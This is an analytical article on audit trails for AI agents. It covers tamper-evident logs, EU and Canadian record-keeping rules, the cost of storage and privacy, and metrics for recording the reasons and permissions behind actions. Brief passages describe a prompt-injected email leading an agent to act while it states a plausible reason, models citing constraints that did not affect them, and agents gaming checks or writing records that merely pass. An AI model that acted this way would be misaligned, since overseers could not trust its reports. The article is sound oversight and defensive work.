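A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. If the agent locks an account through an unmonitored command line between entries 42 and 43, the software still computes entry 43 from entry 42, and every check succeeds. The numbering has a gap only if the software had assigned the action a number. Detecting such an action requires a second source, such as the staff directory's list of disabled accounts.

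Signing an old log has a similar limit. Suppose a company kept its agent's actions in an editable table from March and began signing the table in June. As Nian and colleagues point out, the signature shows that nobody has changed the table since June, but not whether anyone changed it before then. An auditor who sees only that the log is "signed" could easily miss this. Any report of the integrity level should therefore include the date protection began.

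A signature does not guarantee that an entry is true. If the agent records a sign-in from Singapore that never happened, the software will hash and sign that entry like any other.

### Where the log comes from

A developer can capture an agent's actions from inside its software by wrapping the functions that call the model and the tools, so that each call also writes a log entry. The developer can also capture them from outside, using a gateway or a probe in the operating system that observes what passes between the agent and everything else. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agent logs and compares 16 approaches to producing them, most of which work from inside.

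Logging from inside gives a richer record, including the task, the prompt and sometimes the agent's plan, but it misses whatever happens in software the developer did not wrap. Logging at the boundary can catch a command regardless of which part of the agent issued it, but the log may show only that some process disabled an account, and someone then has to match this to a task. Few of the approaches combined the two. Wang and colleagues also found that the logs commonly included inputs, results and timings, but less often reasoning and permissions. Someone has to arrange for reasoning and permissions to be recorded, whereas a program can observe the other three directly.

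*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. Code added to the agent's software pauses the agent at each call and sends the call to a gateway. The gateway extracts all the text in the call, scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks and checks it against the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision in a signed hash chain. Aegis intercepts only calls made through software that the developers have modified, so it would still miss the lock applied through an unmonitored command line.

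The timing of an entry also matters, because a log written after an action can show that an approval rule existed and that the action complied with it, but not that anyone checked the rule first. Sharif's format labels each entry as written before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, it therefore requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and a second entry should follow with the result. If the agent crashes halfway through a deletion, an investigator can find the interrupted action by looking for a first entry with no matching result.

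### Two formats

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard. When the first version appeared in March 2026, the IETF's page listed it as an individual submission that no IETF publication stream had taken up. The August revision expires in February 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

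The format has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry. None of them is for a reason. An entry for a decision must state what kind of decision it was, and may also contain the rule that applied, the number of alternatives considered and a hash of the agent's reasoning. For the account lock, an auditor might learn that the agent considered two alternatives, but not what they were. When a person overrides an agent, however, the entry has room for an explanation in ordinary words.

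OpenTelemetry, an open framework for tracing what software does, represents each piece of work as a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the span that caused it. It also has conventions for naming the spans of agents and their tools. Wang and colleagues describe research systems that use such spans to connect a workflow with its agents, model calls and tool calls. This suits phase coverage and attribution, since the links show which step led to which. But engineers built tracing to find faults, and it does not chain or sign entries by itself. Operators also often keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to find a slow step, but keeping one trace in ten gives an action coverage of about 0.1.

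### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education, migration and biometrics, but probably not the agent that locked the employee's account.

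The article requires systems to log events, but not the reasons for them. Its most specific list applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems' logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could learn from such a log that the system matched a face and that a particular officer confirmed the match, but not why the officer agreed. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record.

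Article 19 also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, according to the privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

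None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Sharif's August revision still gives the old date. It also states that Article 12 requires logging to conform to recognised standards, but the article's text contains no such requirement, so a company should not treat the draft's compliance checklist as legal advice.

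### The cost in time

Recording every action can add little delay, although slowing agents down is a common objection to it. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a fast response.

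This is good evidence that checking calls on one machine adds little delay. The researchers ran everything locally, so a company whose gateway is in another data centre would have to add the network travel time. They say their figure includes intercepting the call, sending it to the gateway, classifying it and checking the rules, but they don't list signing or storing the entry. Those steps are probably fast too. *ATI* reports about 0.17 milliseconds for all of its checks on a request with one tool call, most of it spent verifying signatures. Neither project measured performance under heavy load, when a single chain could become a bottleneck because no entry can be added until the one before it has been hashed.

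False alarms may cause more delay than the checks themselves. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries that resembled an attack. If each flagged call waited one minute for a person to release it, the average delay across all calls would be 720 milliseconds, nearly 90 times the median overhead. This delay comes from blocking actions, so an organisation that only wanted a record could avoid it.

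The experiment did not test whether the record was complete. Nian and colleagues rate Aegis as direct evidence for four of their five dimensions because of the fields it records and how it protects them. They do not report Aegis's action coverage or record fidelity on a real agent. Measuring these would have required an independent count of what the agent did.

### What 617 security findings show

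Nian and colleagues also wanted to show that public agent software falls short of auditability, so they ran Agent Audit, a scanner that looks for security weaknesses in code without running it, on six well-known open-source projects. It reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

These are security findings, and none of them measures logging. The argument for applying them to logs is that a system that fails at basic security is unlikely to meet the more demanding requirements of an audit. This inference is reasonable, since an attacker who can run commands through an unchecked tool may also be able to bypass or falsify the log. But a project could check every input and still log nothing, or keep an excellent log despite dozens of weaknesses. Nian and colleagues accept that the findings are only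 a proxy.

The number is also uncertain. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings and then automatically dismissed 615 as likely false positives. Most of those were dismissed because they reflected deliberate design choices. The six projects also include a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour, whose developers had little reason to prepare for an audit. A count of how many projects record approvals, or protect their logs from editing, would have been more informative. The closest the paper comes is its review of other research, where only two of the approaches it compares protect records against undetected changes.

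A third experiment tested what an auditor could recover without logs. The method subtly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that an auditor with the key can use to tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. This could help with a disputed email, but not with an action such as locking an account, which produces no text to analyse.

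Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their research group built all three tools, and they call for independent replication. The lack of independence affects the feasibility result least, since *ATI*, *aiAuthZ* and *NovaFabric* also build signed or chained logs. The claim that public projects fall short depends much more on one group's scanner and its classification of the findings.

### The cost of storage

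Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, estimates how much data a full record could produce. A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second and writes 2 to 5 kilobytes about each would generate 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. For 100,000 robots over the six months in Article 19, Temel puts the total at more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes). This is the low end of the range, and the high end is about 76 petabytes.

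The total is large mostly because the fleet has so many robots. Each robot would need 300 to 760 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The rate of decisions affects storage even more. A security agent that took 10,000 actions a day, at 5 kilobytes each, would fill about 9 gigabytes in six months. Storage is therefore a serious objection to recording every decision of a self-steering machine, but a weak one for agents that lock accounts or issue refunds.

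The six-month assumption may also change for robots. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, machinery has moved out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent duties, including logging duties, into the machinery rules.

Temel proposes tiered storage, in which the operator keeps everything for 24 hours, then keeps full records only for flagged decisions and summaries of the rest, and finally moves to a compressed archive. Temel expects compression to reduce 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5. That estimate is based on a preliminary analysis, and Temel tested the system only in simulation.

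Lossless compression preserves the whole record, but summaries discard detail. Suppose an organisation replaces full records with summaries after a day unless someone flags the action. If an employee returns from two weeks' leave to find her account locked, and nobody flagged the lock within that day, only a summary is left, although the agent wrote a complete record at the time. Because fidelity falls as records age, an organisation that uses tiered retention should measure it at the age when complaints usually arrive.

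### Privacy

A complete record of the account lock would include where and when the employee signed in and which address received her mail. If the agent checked 500 colleagues before settling on her, the record might hold the same details about them. This conflicts with data minimisation, the principle in EU privacy law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how to design a record, and list redaction, encryption, hashes and selective recording as ways to satisfy it. They don't establish which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

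Sharif's format stores hashes instead of content. An entry for the lock would name the tool that disables accounts but contain only a hash of the account name. If the company later produces the original text, an auditor can confirm that it matches the hash. Without the original, the auditor can't read which account the agent locked. Hashing therefore lowers record fidelity unless the company stores the original elsewhere, and then the company still holds the personal data.

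Hashed data can be recovered by guessing when there are few possible values. If a company has 5,000 accounts and the hash covers only an account name, anyone with the staff list can hash all 5,000 names in a moment and see which one matches. The draft states that nobody can reverse a hash, which is true for a long, unpredictable text but not for a short list of names. The draft itself tells organisations to identify entries that contain personal data even in hashed form.

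The right to have personal data erased is a harder problem, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. Sharif replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its time and original hash, and verifiers accept that the hash no longer matches the content. But the tombstone overwrites the outcome with "success", so an auditor can't tell from it whether the original action succeeded or a rule blocked it. An administrator could also use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing entry and cite privacy law as the reason.

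*aiAuthZ* avoids the mismatch by computing each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the content, leaving out the encrypted content itself. The operator can then erase the content without breaking the chain, and the erasure adds its own entry. The auditor can still see that the agent asked to disable an account and that the service allowed it. *NovaFabric* addresses the related need to record that someone removed a secret, such as a password, from a log, without revealing the secret.

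Selective recording reduces storage and the amount of personal data held by leaving some kinds of action out of scope. If the company decides that looking up a colleague's sign-in history no longer needs an entry, the auditor can no longer see those searches, but coverage does not fall, because it is calculated only over actions that need an entry. NIST requires organisations to explain their choice of event types in writing, which at least gives an auditor something to challenge.

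## The case for recording the reason for each action

A company could log every action its agent takes, chain and sign the entries, and still be unable to tell an employee why the agent locked her out. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, a post on a personal software blog, describes the same problem with a refund. A support agent refuses a customer's request, and three weeks later somebody has to explain why. The complete log shows that the agent read the order history, checked the return window, retrieved the exact text of the refund policy and sent its reply, but it doesn't show why those facts led to a refusal.

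### Sound decisions and lucky ones

Suppose two agents correctly refuse the same refund request, because the customer bought the item 45 days ago and the policy allows 30. The first agent compared the dates. The second misread the policy as excluding sale items, and this was one. Both made the same lookups in the same order, so their logs are identical. The second agent will go on refusing refunds for sale items, even when customers return them within a week. A reviewer who has only the log can't tell the two agents apart until those customers complain. If the second agent had recorded "sale item, not returnable", the reviewer could have found the mistake even though this refusal was correct.

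This is the best argument for recording reasons: they can expose a bad rule before it does any harm.

A log of actions helps to some extent. In OpenSec, Barnes could tell from the order of events whether an agent had checked trusted evidence before it isolated a machine. But this shows only that the agent had the evidence, just as both refund agents had read the policy. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out that, in the tests developers use to compare agents, a pass can come from a shortcut and a good score can hide dangerous actions. They recommend analysing the logs, which should expose any shortcut that involves a visible step, such as opening a file of answers, but misreading a policy involves no such step.

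An engineer can often infer an unrecorded reason by reading the prompt and the retrieved policy and guessing how the model combined them. But according to the blog post, she is then supplying the reason from her own judgment, one case at a time. By the time a customer complains, the company may have changed the prompt, the policy or the model, so rerunning the agent shows only how it would decide today.

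The other argument is that a reason tells the person affected which of the facts they know about their own case are worth bringing up. The employee may know that she appeared to be in Singapore because she was using the company's remote-access service, and possibly nobody else knows this. She will mention it only if somebody tells her that the Singapore sign-in counted against her.

Some people think the owner of a locked account is owed a reason even if the lock was correct. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* separates substantive fairness, which includes accuracy and non-discrimination, from procedural fairness, which includes the right to an explanation. On this view, a company that correctly locks an account but refuses to say why has still treated the account's owner unfairly.

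If a thief controls the account, an explanation of the lock tells the thief what to avoid next time. The company can meet this reasonable objection by recording the full reason and releasing it only after confirming who is asking. Another objection is that people often act without writing down why. An analyst who locked the account at 03:12 might have typed only two words, but her manager can ask her about it the next morning. A language model keeps no memory of the run beyond what the surrounding software saved, so if someone questions it later, it has to work from the log like any other reader.

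### Legal duties to give reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled credit applicants in the United States to specific reasons when a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and rules out explanations such as that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to tianpan.co, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has taken the position that a lender cannot excuse a vague reason by claiming that its model is too complex to explain.

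The standard is still fairly low. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so the applicant learns which fact mattered but not how long a residence would have been enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of AI systems in most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring. A person affected by such a decision can obtain an explanation from the organisation that used the system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the article does not require anyone to record a reason when the decision is made, so an organisation could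 wait for a request and then write the explanation from whatever records it has kept.

EU data protection law also gives people a right to explanations, and the courts have tied it to the ability to object. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated credit assessments must get an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, as Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit* reports. The Dutch data protection authority takes a similar view in draft guidelines, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. It distinguishes general explanations, which describe how a process works and how it weighs its factors overall, from specific ones. For the account lock, "we lock accounts after two sign-ins too far apart for one traveller, plus one further sign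 of compromise" would be general. "We locked yours because of Manchester, Singapore and a new forwarding rule" would be specific. A company can write the general explanation before its agent has done anything, but the specific one requires a record of the individual decision. (The EU's Digital Services Act separately makes online platforms give reasons for removing users' posts.)

Canada's rules go further than the others in addressing the record itself. The 2023 version of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2019) requires federal departments to document an automated system's decisions, give affected people a meaningful explanation of how and why the system reached them, and tell people how to challenge them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the government's published assessment of one project, adds that the explanation must include the principal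 factors behind the decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make systems more transparent, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and not to private companies. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers systems that only assist an official, such as software that generates a score or summary for an officer who then makes the decision. Reasons matter for these systems too, because the officer's decision may depend on what the summary left out.

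Departments must complete a questionnaire about each system before it goes into use. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), published on the Canadian public service's shared wiki, contains the wording from spring 2025. Several questions concern the audit trail:

- Does it capture all the system's recommendations or decisions?
- Does it trace the chain of legislative authority for the decision?
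- Does it identify the exact version of the system used for each decision?
- Does it show who the authorised decision-maker is?
- Does it capture information that can help to generate an explanation?

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* includes a separate question on whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions when required. As of May 2026, the tool's official page still lists audit trails and system-produced reasons among the topics.

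The answers affect a project's score, but only slightly. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The deduction would move a project with 88 risk points (52%) from Level III, "high impact", to Level II, where the requirements are lighter, by lowering its score to 74.8 points (44%). But a department can miss 15 mitigation points and still get the deduction, and the section with the questions on reasons averages less than two points a question. Unless the explanation question and the reasons question are worth far more than the rest, a department could answer "no" to both and still get the deduction.

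The questions are also about whether a system can produce reasons, so a department would still answer "yes" if its system produced them for only half of its decisions. None of these laws requires an organisation to report the share of its decisions that have reasons. The laws also concern decisions about people, so they generally don't require a reason when an agent restarts a server or deletes a database.

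### Codes, fields and sentences

A recorded reason can take several forms. The simplest is a code from a fixed list. UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. Each car needs a recorder that stores certain events with the date, the time and, where the regulation lists them, the reason. When the system demands that the driver take over, the recorder must store one of these:

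- a planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit
- an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather
- the driver not being available
- the driver being absent or unbuckled
- a system failure
- the driver braking or accelerating

After a crash, investigators usually ask first whether the car or the driver was in control, and these codes suit that question. They are also easy to count across thousands of cars. But roadworks, heavy rain and missing lane markings all produce the same code. The codes also cover only changes of control, so they give no reason for the car's ordinary steering and braking.

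The 03:12 lock could have a reason in any of three forms:

| Form | Possible entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | R07: suspected stolen credentials | Count it; compare it between months |
| Structured fields | Factor 1: sign-ins 38 minutes apart, Manchester and Singapore. Factor 2: forwarding rule created 03:11. Rule: clause 4 | Count it; look up each factor |
| Free text | "The sign-ins and the forwarding rule point to stolen credentials, and a lock stops the forwarding at once" | Follow the argument; look up whatever it happens to mention |

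tianpan.co recommends structured fields, including each factor and its weight, the policy applied and the agent's confidence. A lender could then find out how often "insufficient account history" led to a refusal, and whether that share rose after a change to the agent's instructions. This is a real advantage, since nobody can read 10,000 paragraphs a week. The weights deserve more suspicion. If a language model reports that the forwarding rule counted for 0.7 of its decision, that number is the model's own estimate, and nothing has measured it.

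Structured fields can also miss the reason altogether. *Template*, a decision-log schema for agents built with Microsoft's Copilot tools, has 22 required fields, but none holds the reason for a decision, even though the schema's full title includes "Reasoning + Confidence". The closest fields list the sources the agent used and the policies it invoked. The schema's optional reason codes explain why the agent was uncertain rather than why it acted.

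Free text can record something the form's designer did not expect, such as a sign-in from a device the company had reported stolen. It can also be long and fluent without explaining the action. "Following a thorough assessment of multiple risk indicators, the account was secured as a precaution" would pass any software check for a blank field, but it gives the employee nothing specific to dispute.

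An organisation could combine several forms, using a code for counting, fields for the evidence and one sentence to connect the evidence to the action. TechTarget sensibly advises keeping enough practical evidence for someone to understand how the decision was made, without documenting every internal calculation.

It also matters when the agent writes the reason. tianpan.co recommends making an agent commit to a decision, the main factors behind it and the rule it is applying before it acts. A written reason can influence the action only if it comes first. Even then, it may not be the real reason, and tianpan.co suggests labelling any reason that comes from the model as the model's own account.

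### The documented-justification rate

The documented-justification rate puts this view into a single number:

```
documented-justification rate =
    actions in scope whose record holds a reason that meets a stated standard
    ÷ all actions in scope
```

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in scope in a month. The log contains 940 of them. Of those, 893 have something in the reason field, and 620 have a reason that a reviewer can check. The company can then report at least three percentages, all correctly calculated:

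| Figure | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 893 ÷ 940 | Logged actions with something in the reason field |
| 89% | 893 ÷ 1,000 | All actions with something in the reason field |
| 62% | 620 ÷ 1,000 | All actions with a reason a reviewer can check |

The 95% figure leaves out the 60 actions that never reached the log, so it is not a documented-justification rate. The 89% figure is, but it only requires that the field not be blank. The 62% figure uses the standard that matters to people who focus on reasons. Readers can therefore learn little from a percentage reported without its standard and denominator.

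The 380 actions without a checkable reason fall into three groups: 60 are missing from the log, 47 have a blank reason, and 273 have a reason that nobody can check. Software that looks for blank fields will not find the last group. If the company made the reason field mandatory, the agent would fill in the 47 blanks. The first figure would rise to 100% and the second to 94%, but the third would not change if the new entries all read "suspicious activity".

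"Checkable" needs a definition. One workable standard would require a reason to include evidence a reviewer can find and an explanation of how that evidence supports the action. "Suspicious activity" fails both tests. "Sign-in from Singapore at 03:09" passes the first but not the second, since employees travel. "Sign-ins from Manchester and Singapore 38 minutes apart, too far for one traveller" passes both. The "length of residence" that US lenders may give as a reason would fail the second test, so a lender could comply with Regulation B and still have a rate near zero. A stricter standard might also require an explanation of why a milder action, such as a password reset, was not enough. An organisation that tightens its standard should expect its rate to fall, and shouldn't compare the new figure with the old one.

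The overall rate can also obscure missing reasons for the most serious actions. If 980 of the 1,000 actions were password resets and 20 were deletions of customer data, the rate could be 62% even if none of the deletions had a checkable reason. It would make sense to report serious actions separately and expect a rate close to 100% for them.

A recorded reason counts towards the 620 even if it proves wrong when somebody checks it, so a high rate does not mean that the agent's actions were justified. A reader could easily take "62% documented justification" to mean that 62% of the actions were justified, and the company would have little incentive to correct the mistake.

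Many logging methods don't record the reasons for an agent's actions, so an organisation using them would have no documented justifications to count. Later tools can only infer the missing reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat a method as recording reasoning only if it keeps plans or rationales that explain how the agent chose or revised its actions; prompts and replies alone don't qualify. At least two of the 16 methods in their survey meet this standard. AgentTrace stores reasoning next to the events it relates to, and Agent Execution Records divide each step into intent, observation, inference, evidence and changes of plan. The survey covers research methods, so the share that record reasoning could be higher or lower among commercial products.

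### Temel's justified-action record

Temel proposes a framework in which a robot stores four things for each action: the command, the alternatives it considered, the reason for its choice, and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently. Temel calls this a "justified action".

In one simulated case, the robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The rationale gives the distance and a collision risk of 0.70. The record also shows that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. It links each step from the sensors to the decision: the laser scan, a cluster of points, the classification of that cluster as a pedestrian, the distance, the risk and the stop.

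The alternative conditions are the most useful part because an investigator can learn from them exactly what would have changed the outcome. An engineer can test them by replaying the decision with the worker at 2.1 metres. An equivalent entry for the account lock might read "would have paged the analyst if there had been no forwarding rule". That would be harder to test, since a language model may decide differently when run twice on the same input.

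The robot can produce such a record because its planner compares candidate actions against explicit goals and limits, and the software can copy the rationale from that comparison. The software can't do the same for the neural network that classified the cluster of points as a pedestrian, so the record contains the classification and its confidence but not the reason for it.

Temel defines three measures, calculated from the stored records:

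| Measure | Formula | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | Factors with a documented link to sensor evidence ÷ all factors that influenced the decision | 98.6% |
| Temporal continuity | 1 − (total length of gaps in the record ÷ length of the period) | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | [action in log] × [alternatives in log] × [rationale in log], where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false | 98.1% |

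Decision reconstructability is the closest measure to a documented-justification rate. Its formula multiplies three terms, so a decision scores 1 only if its record is complete. A record with the action and the rationale but no alternatives scores 0.

Evidence traceability is the share of factors behind an action that have a complete documented link to the sensors. If a stop depended on three factors and two had such a link, the score would be 0.67. A companion measure gives partial credit for incomplete links. If the third factor had two of its three steps documented, the companion score would be (1 + 1 + 0.67) ÷ 3, or 0.89.

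Temel tested the framework on 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse, with 100 in each of five scenarios, such as a clear path or an approaching forklift. The paper reports that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which is a success rate of 95.4%, but it gives the rate as 98.1%. That figure is the average of the five scenario rates, which should equal the overall rate because the scenarios were the same size. The scenario rates can't be right either, because 100 decisions that each score 0 or 1 must produce a whole percentage, and the paper gives values such as 96.6% and 98.2%. The temporal figures also conflict, since the paper reports five missing records out of 500 but its scenario results imply only one.

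Even the corrected figure can't show how often a real robot would lose its reasons, because Temel chose the failure rates. The simulation cut off 2% of rationales and let 2.5% of the alternative conditions time out. If these failures are independent, about 22 decisions in 500 should fail, and 23 did. The experiment does show that the measure detects deliberately introduced failures, which is worth confirming.

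Temel compares the framework with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate which inputs most influenced a model's output. Temel gives them evidence traceability scores of 25–35%, estimated from what each method was designed to do rather than from running it. Both methods explain single predictions and weren't designed to keep a record of decisions, so they would score poorly on these measures however well they explained those predictions.

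More fundamentally, the measures test whether a reason is present, not whether it is true. If the robot mistook a cardboard box for a worker, its record would still score 1 because it would contain an action, alternatives and a rationale. A rationale that read "stopped because stopping was best" would also score 1. The denominator for evidence traceability is supposed to include every factor that influenced the decision, but Temel calculates the measures only from the log, so a factor that the robot used but never recorded can't lower the score. Temel acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether investigators find the records useful.

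Recording the reason for each action seems to take little time. In the simulation, it took about 0.12 milliseconds per decision. At ten decisions a second, each decision has 100 milliseconds, so recording uses about 0.1% of that time, a tenth of the share given in the paper.

### No lasting change without a record

Temel's robot acts even when its rationale is missing. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, July 2026) would not allow this. It requires that a record of the reasoning, including a verdict, exist before an agent's software can save a memory, approve a plan, update an obligation or make any other lasting change. Temel's framework is also called TRACE but is unrelated.

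The process has two stages. First, a component submits a record in a fixed format. A service checks it against the format's rules, then either stores it or rejects it with a list of errors. Nobody can edit a stored record, so corrections go in as new versions. Second, the component that would make the change reads the record and decides whether to go ahead. If the record is incomplete or unreadable, the component must hold the change back. Either way, it adds its decision to the record.

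The format has fields for much more than a rationale, including the claim and its type, the premises, the assumptions that connect them to the claim, the evidence, the objections, whatever is missing, and the verdict. For the account lock, the claim might be that someone has stolen the employee's password. The connecting assumption would be that nobody can travel from Manchester to Singapore in 38 minutes. The obvious objection is that a remote-access service can make a person in Manchester appear to be in Singapore, and the missing evidence would be a list of that service's addresses. A verdict of "defer" would then mean that the agent should get the list before locking the account. If the agent filled in these fields honestly, the record would contain the employee's best defence before she woke up.

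Chang and Chang illustrate the rule with a flood rescue. A model predicts with high confidence that a rescue plan will work, but its own scores show that the prediction has little support and that the situation is unlike its training data. The system records a decision to defer the plan and request a drone observation. After the drone reports, the system revises the record and approves a different route. They present this as an illustration, not a result. They have designed a benchmark to compare their eight-stage procedure for writing records with a single request to a model, but they leave a full test of the system to future work. There is therefore no evidence yet that the rule improves decisions, or of how much it would slow them down.

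The rule would prevent missing records and blank reasons, two of the three problems in the 1,000-action example, for any action that passed through the check. It would help less with the 273 reasons that nobody could check. Software can confirm that the evidence field contains something, and perhaps that the sign-in it names took place. It is much harder to check whether the evidence supports the claim, and a model under pressure to get its records accepted might learn only to write records that pass.

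Chang and Chang anticipate part of this objection. They argue that language models do not really reason, yet their procedure uses language models to fill in much of the record. They answer that the format lets other components check and reject what an unreliable model proposes. This is convincing for errors that a check can detect, such as an invented sign-in, but less convincing for a well-organised argument that reaches the wrong conclusion from real evidence. They acknowledge that the scores in a record measure compliance with a declared policy and not the quality of the reasoning.

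Blocking every change that lacks a valid record can also do harm. If the record service fails at 03:12, the agent can't lock the account, and the forwarding rule keeps sending out the employee's mail. A company might reasonably want to let the agent take urgent, easily reversed actions first and file the record within minutes, but the rule forbids this. The rule may also miss some actions that should have a recorded reason. An agent that searches the sign-in histories of 500 colleagues changes nothing lasting, but those colleagues might well want to know why it looked.

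Even a good record does not determine whether the agent may act. Chang and Chang limit the verdict to how well the evidence supports the claim, and the component that acts must apply its own policy. Two companies could read the same record, agree that the password was almost certainly stolen, and act differently because one lets its agent lock accounts and the other requires it to page an analyst.

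## The case for recording the rule that permitted the action

Whether an agent may lock an account depends on the company's rules as well as on the evidence of theft. People who focus on permissions want the record to show which rule allowed the lock, which version of the rule applied, what facts the check used and who approved it. They also want a component other than the agent's model to write the record.

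Their main argument is that an agent's own explanation is weak evidence. If an attacker's email told the agent to lock the account, the agent could still give the two sign-ins as a plausible reason. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, warns that a language model can cite constraints that had no effect on what it did. A stated reason therefore needs support from a fixed check, such as a record that a tool enforced a limit. Companies already apply this standard to employees, who can't prove that a manager approved a purchase by writing "my manager approved this" on the expense claim. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

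Solozobov also compared how much evidence different kinds of systems produce without extra equipment. Systems that follow fixed rules produced five of six kinds of evidence, such as the logic of a decision and its thresholds. Systems that combine rules with machine learning produced three, machine learning with human review produced one, and groups of cooperating agents produced none. These are one researcher's ratings, not measurements, and they exclude simpler single agents. But they suggest that someone might put a rule-based checker in front of an agent because the checker's decisions are easy to document even if the agent's are not.

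### From request to lock

With such a checker, the 03:12 lock would take five steps:

1. The agent asks to disable user-4417, and software between the agent and the staff directory holds the request.
2. The checker compares the request with the company's rules for disabling accounts.
3. The checker allows the request, denies it or sends it to a person.
4. The checker writes an authorization record.
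5. If the checker or the person allowed the request, the software passes it to the directory, which disables the account.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a working checker of this kind. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists what it may do and within what limits. The checker confirms that the passport is active and covers the requested action, finds the policy for that action, and confirms that someone has verified the agent's identity to the level the policy requires. It then tests the policy's rules one by one. It denies the request if any of these checks fails or if no policy exists. The rules can only compare numbers and look things up in lists, so the same request always gets the same decision. The design includes sending requests to a person, but the software doesn't do this yet.

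For the account lock, a full authorization record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Disable user-4417; from sec-agent-02 at 03:12:03 |
| Origin of the request | Standing instruction from the security team |
| Rule matched | Identity policy, version 7, clause 4 |
| Facts checked | Sign-ins 38 minutes apart (sign-in service); forwarding rule created 03:11 (mail server); not an executive (staff directory) |
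| Decision | Allow |
| Approval | Not required |
| Outcome | Account disabled at 03:12:04 |

The version number matters because rules change. If the company tightens clause 4 in June, an auditor who looks it up in July will read a rule that didn't exist on the night of the lock. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing agents that run on a local machine, avoids this by recording a fingerprint of the policy when the checker applies it, rather than taking one later from the current policy file. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise includes the policy's identifier and version in its minimal record.

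Knowing where the request came from could expose the attacker's email. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the checker's input includes whether an instruction came from the person the agent works for or from something the agent read. A company could then refuse any lock that began with an incoming email, however good the agent's stated reason. The agent's name alone would not be enough. Wang and colleagues' survey of logging methods counts a method as recording permissions only if it stores the information that determines whether an action is allowed.

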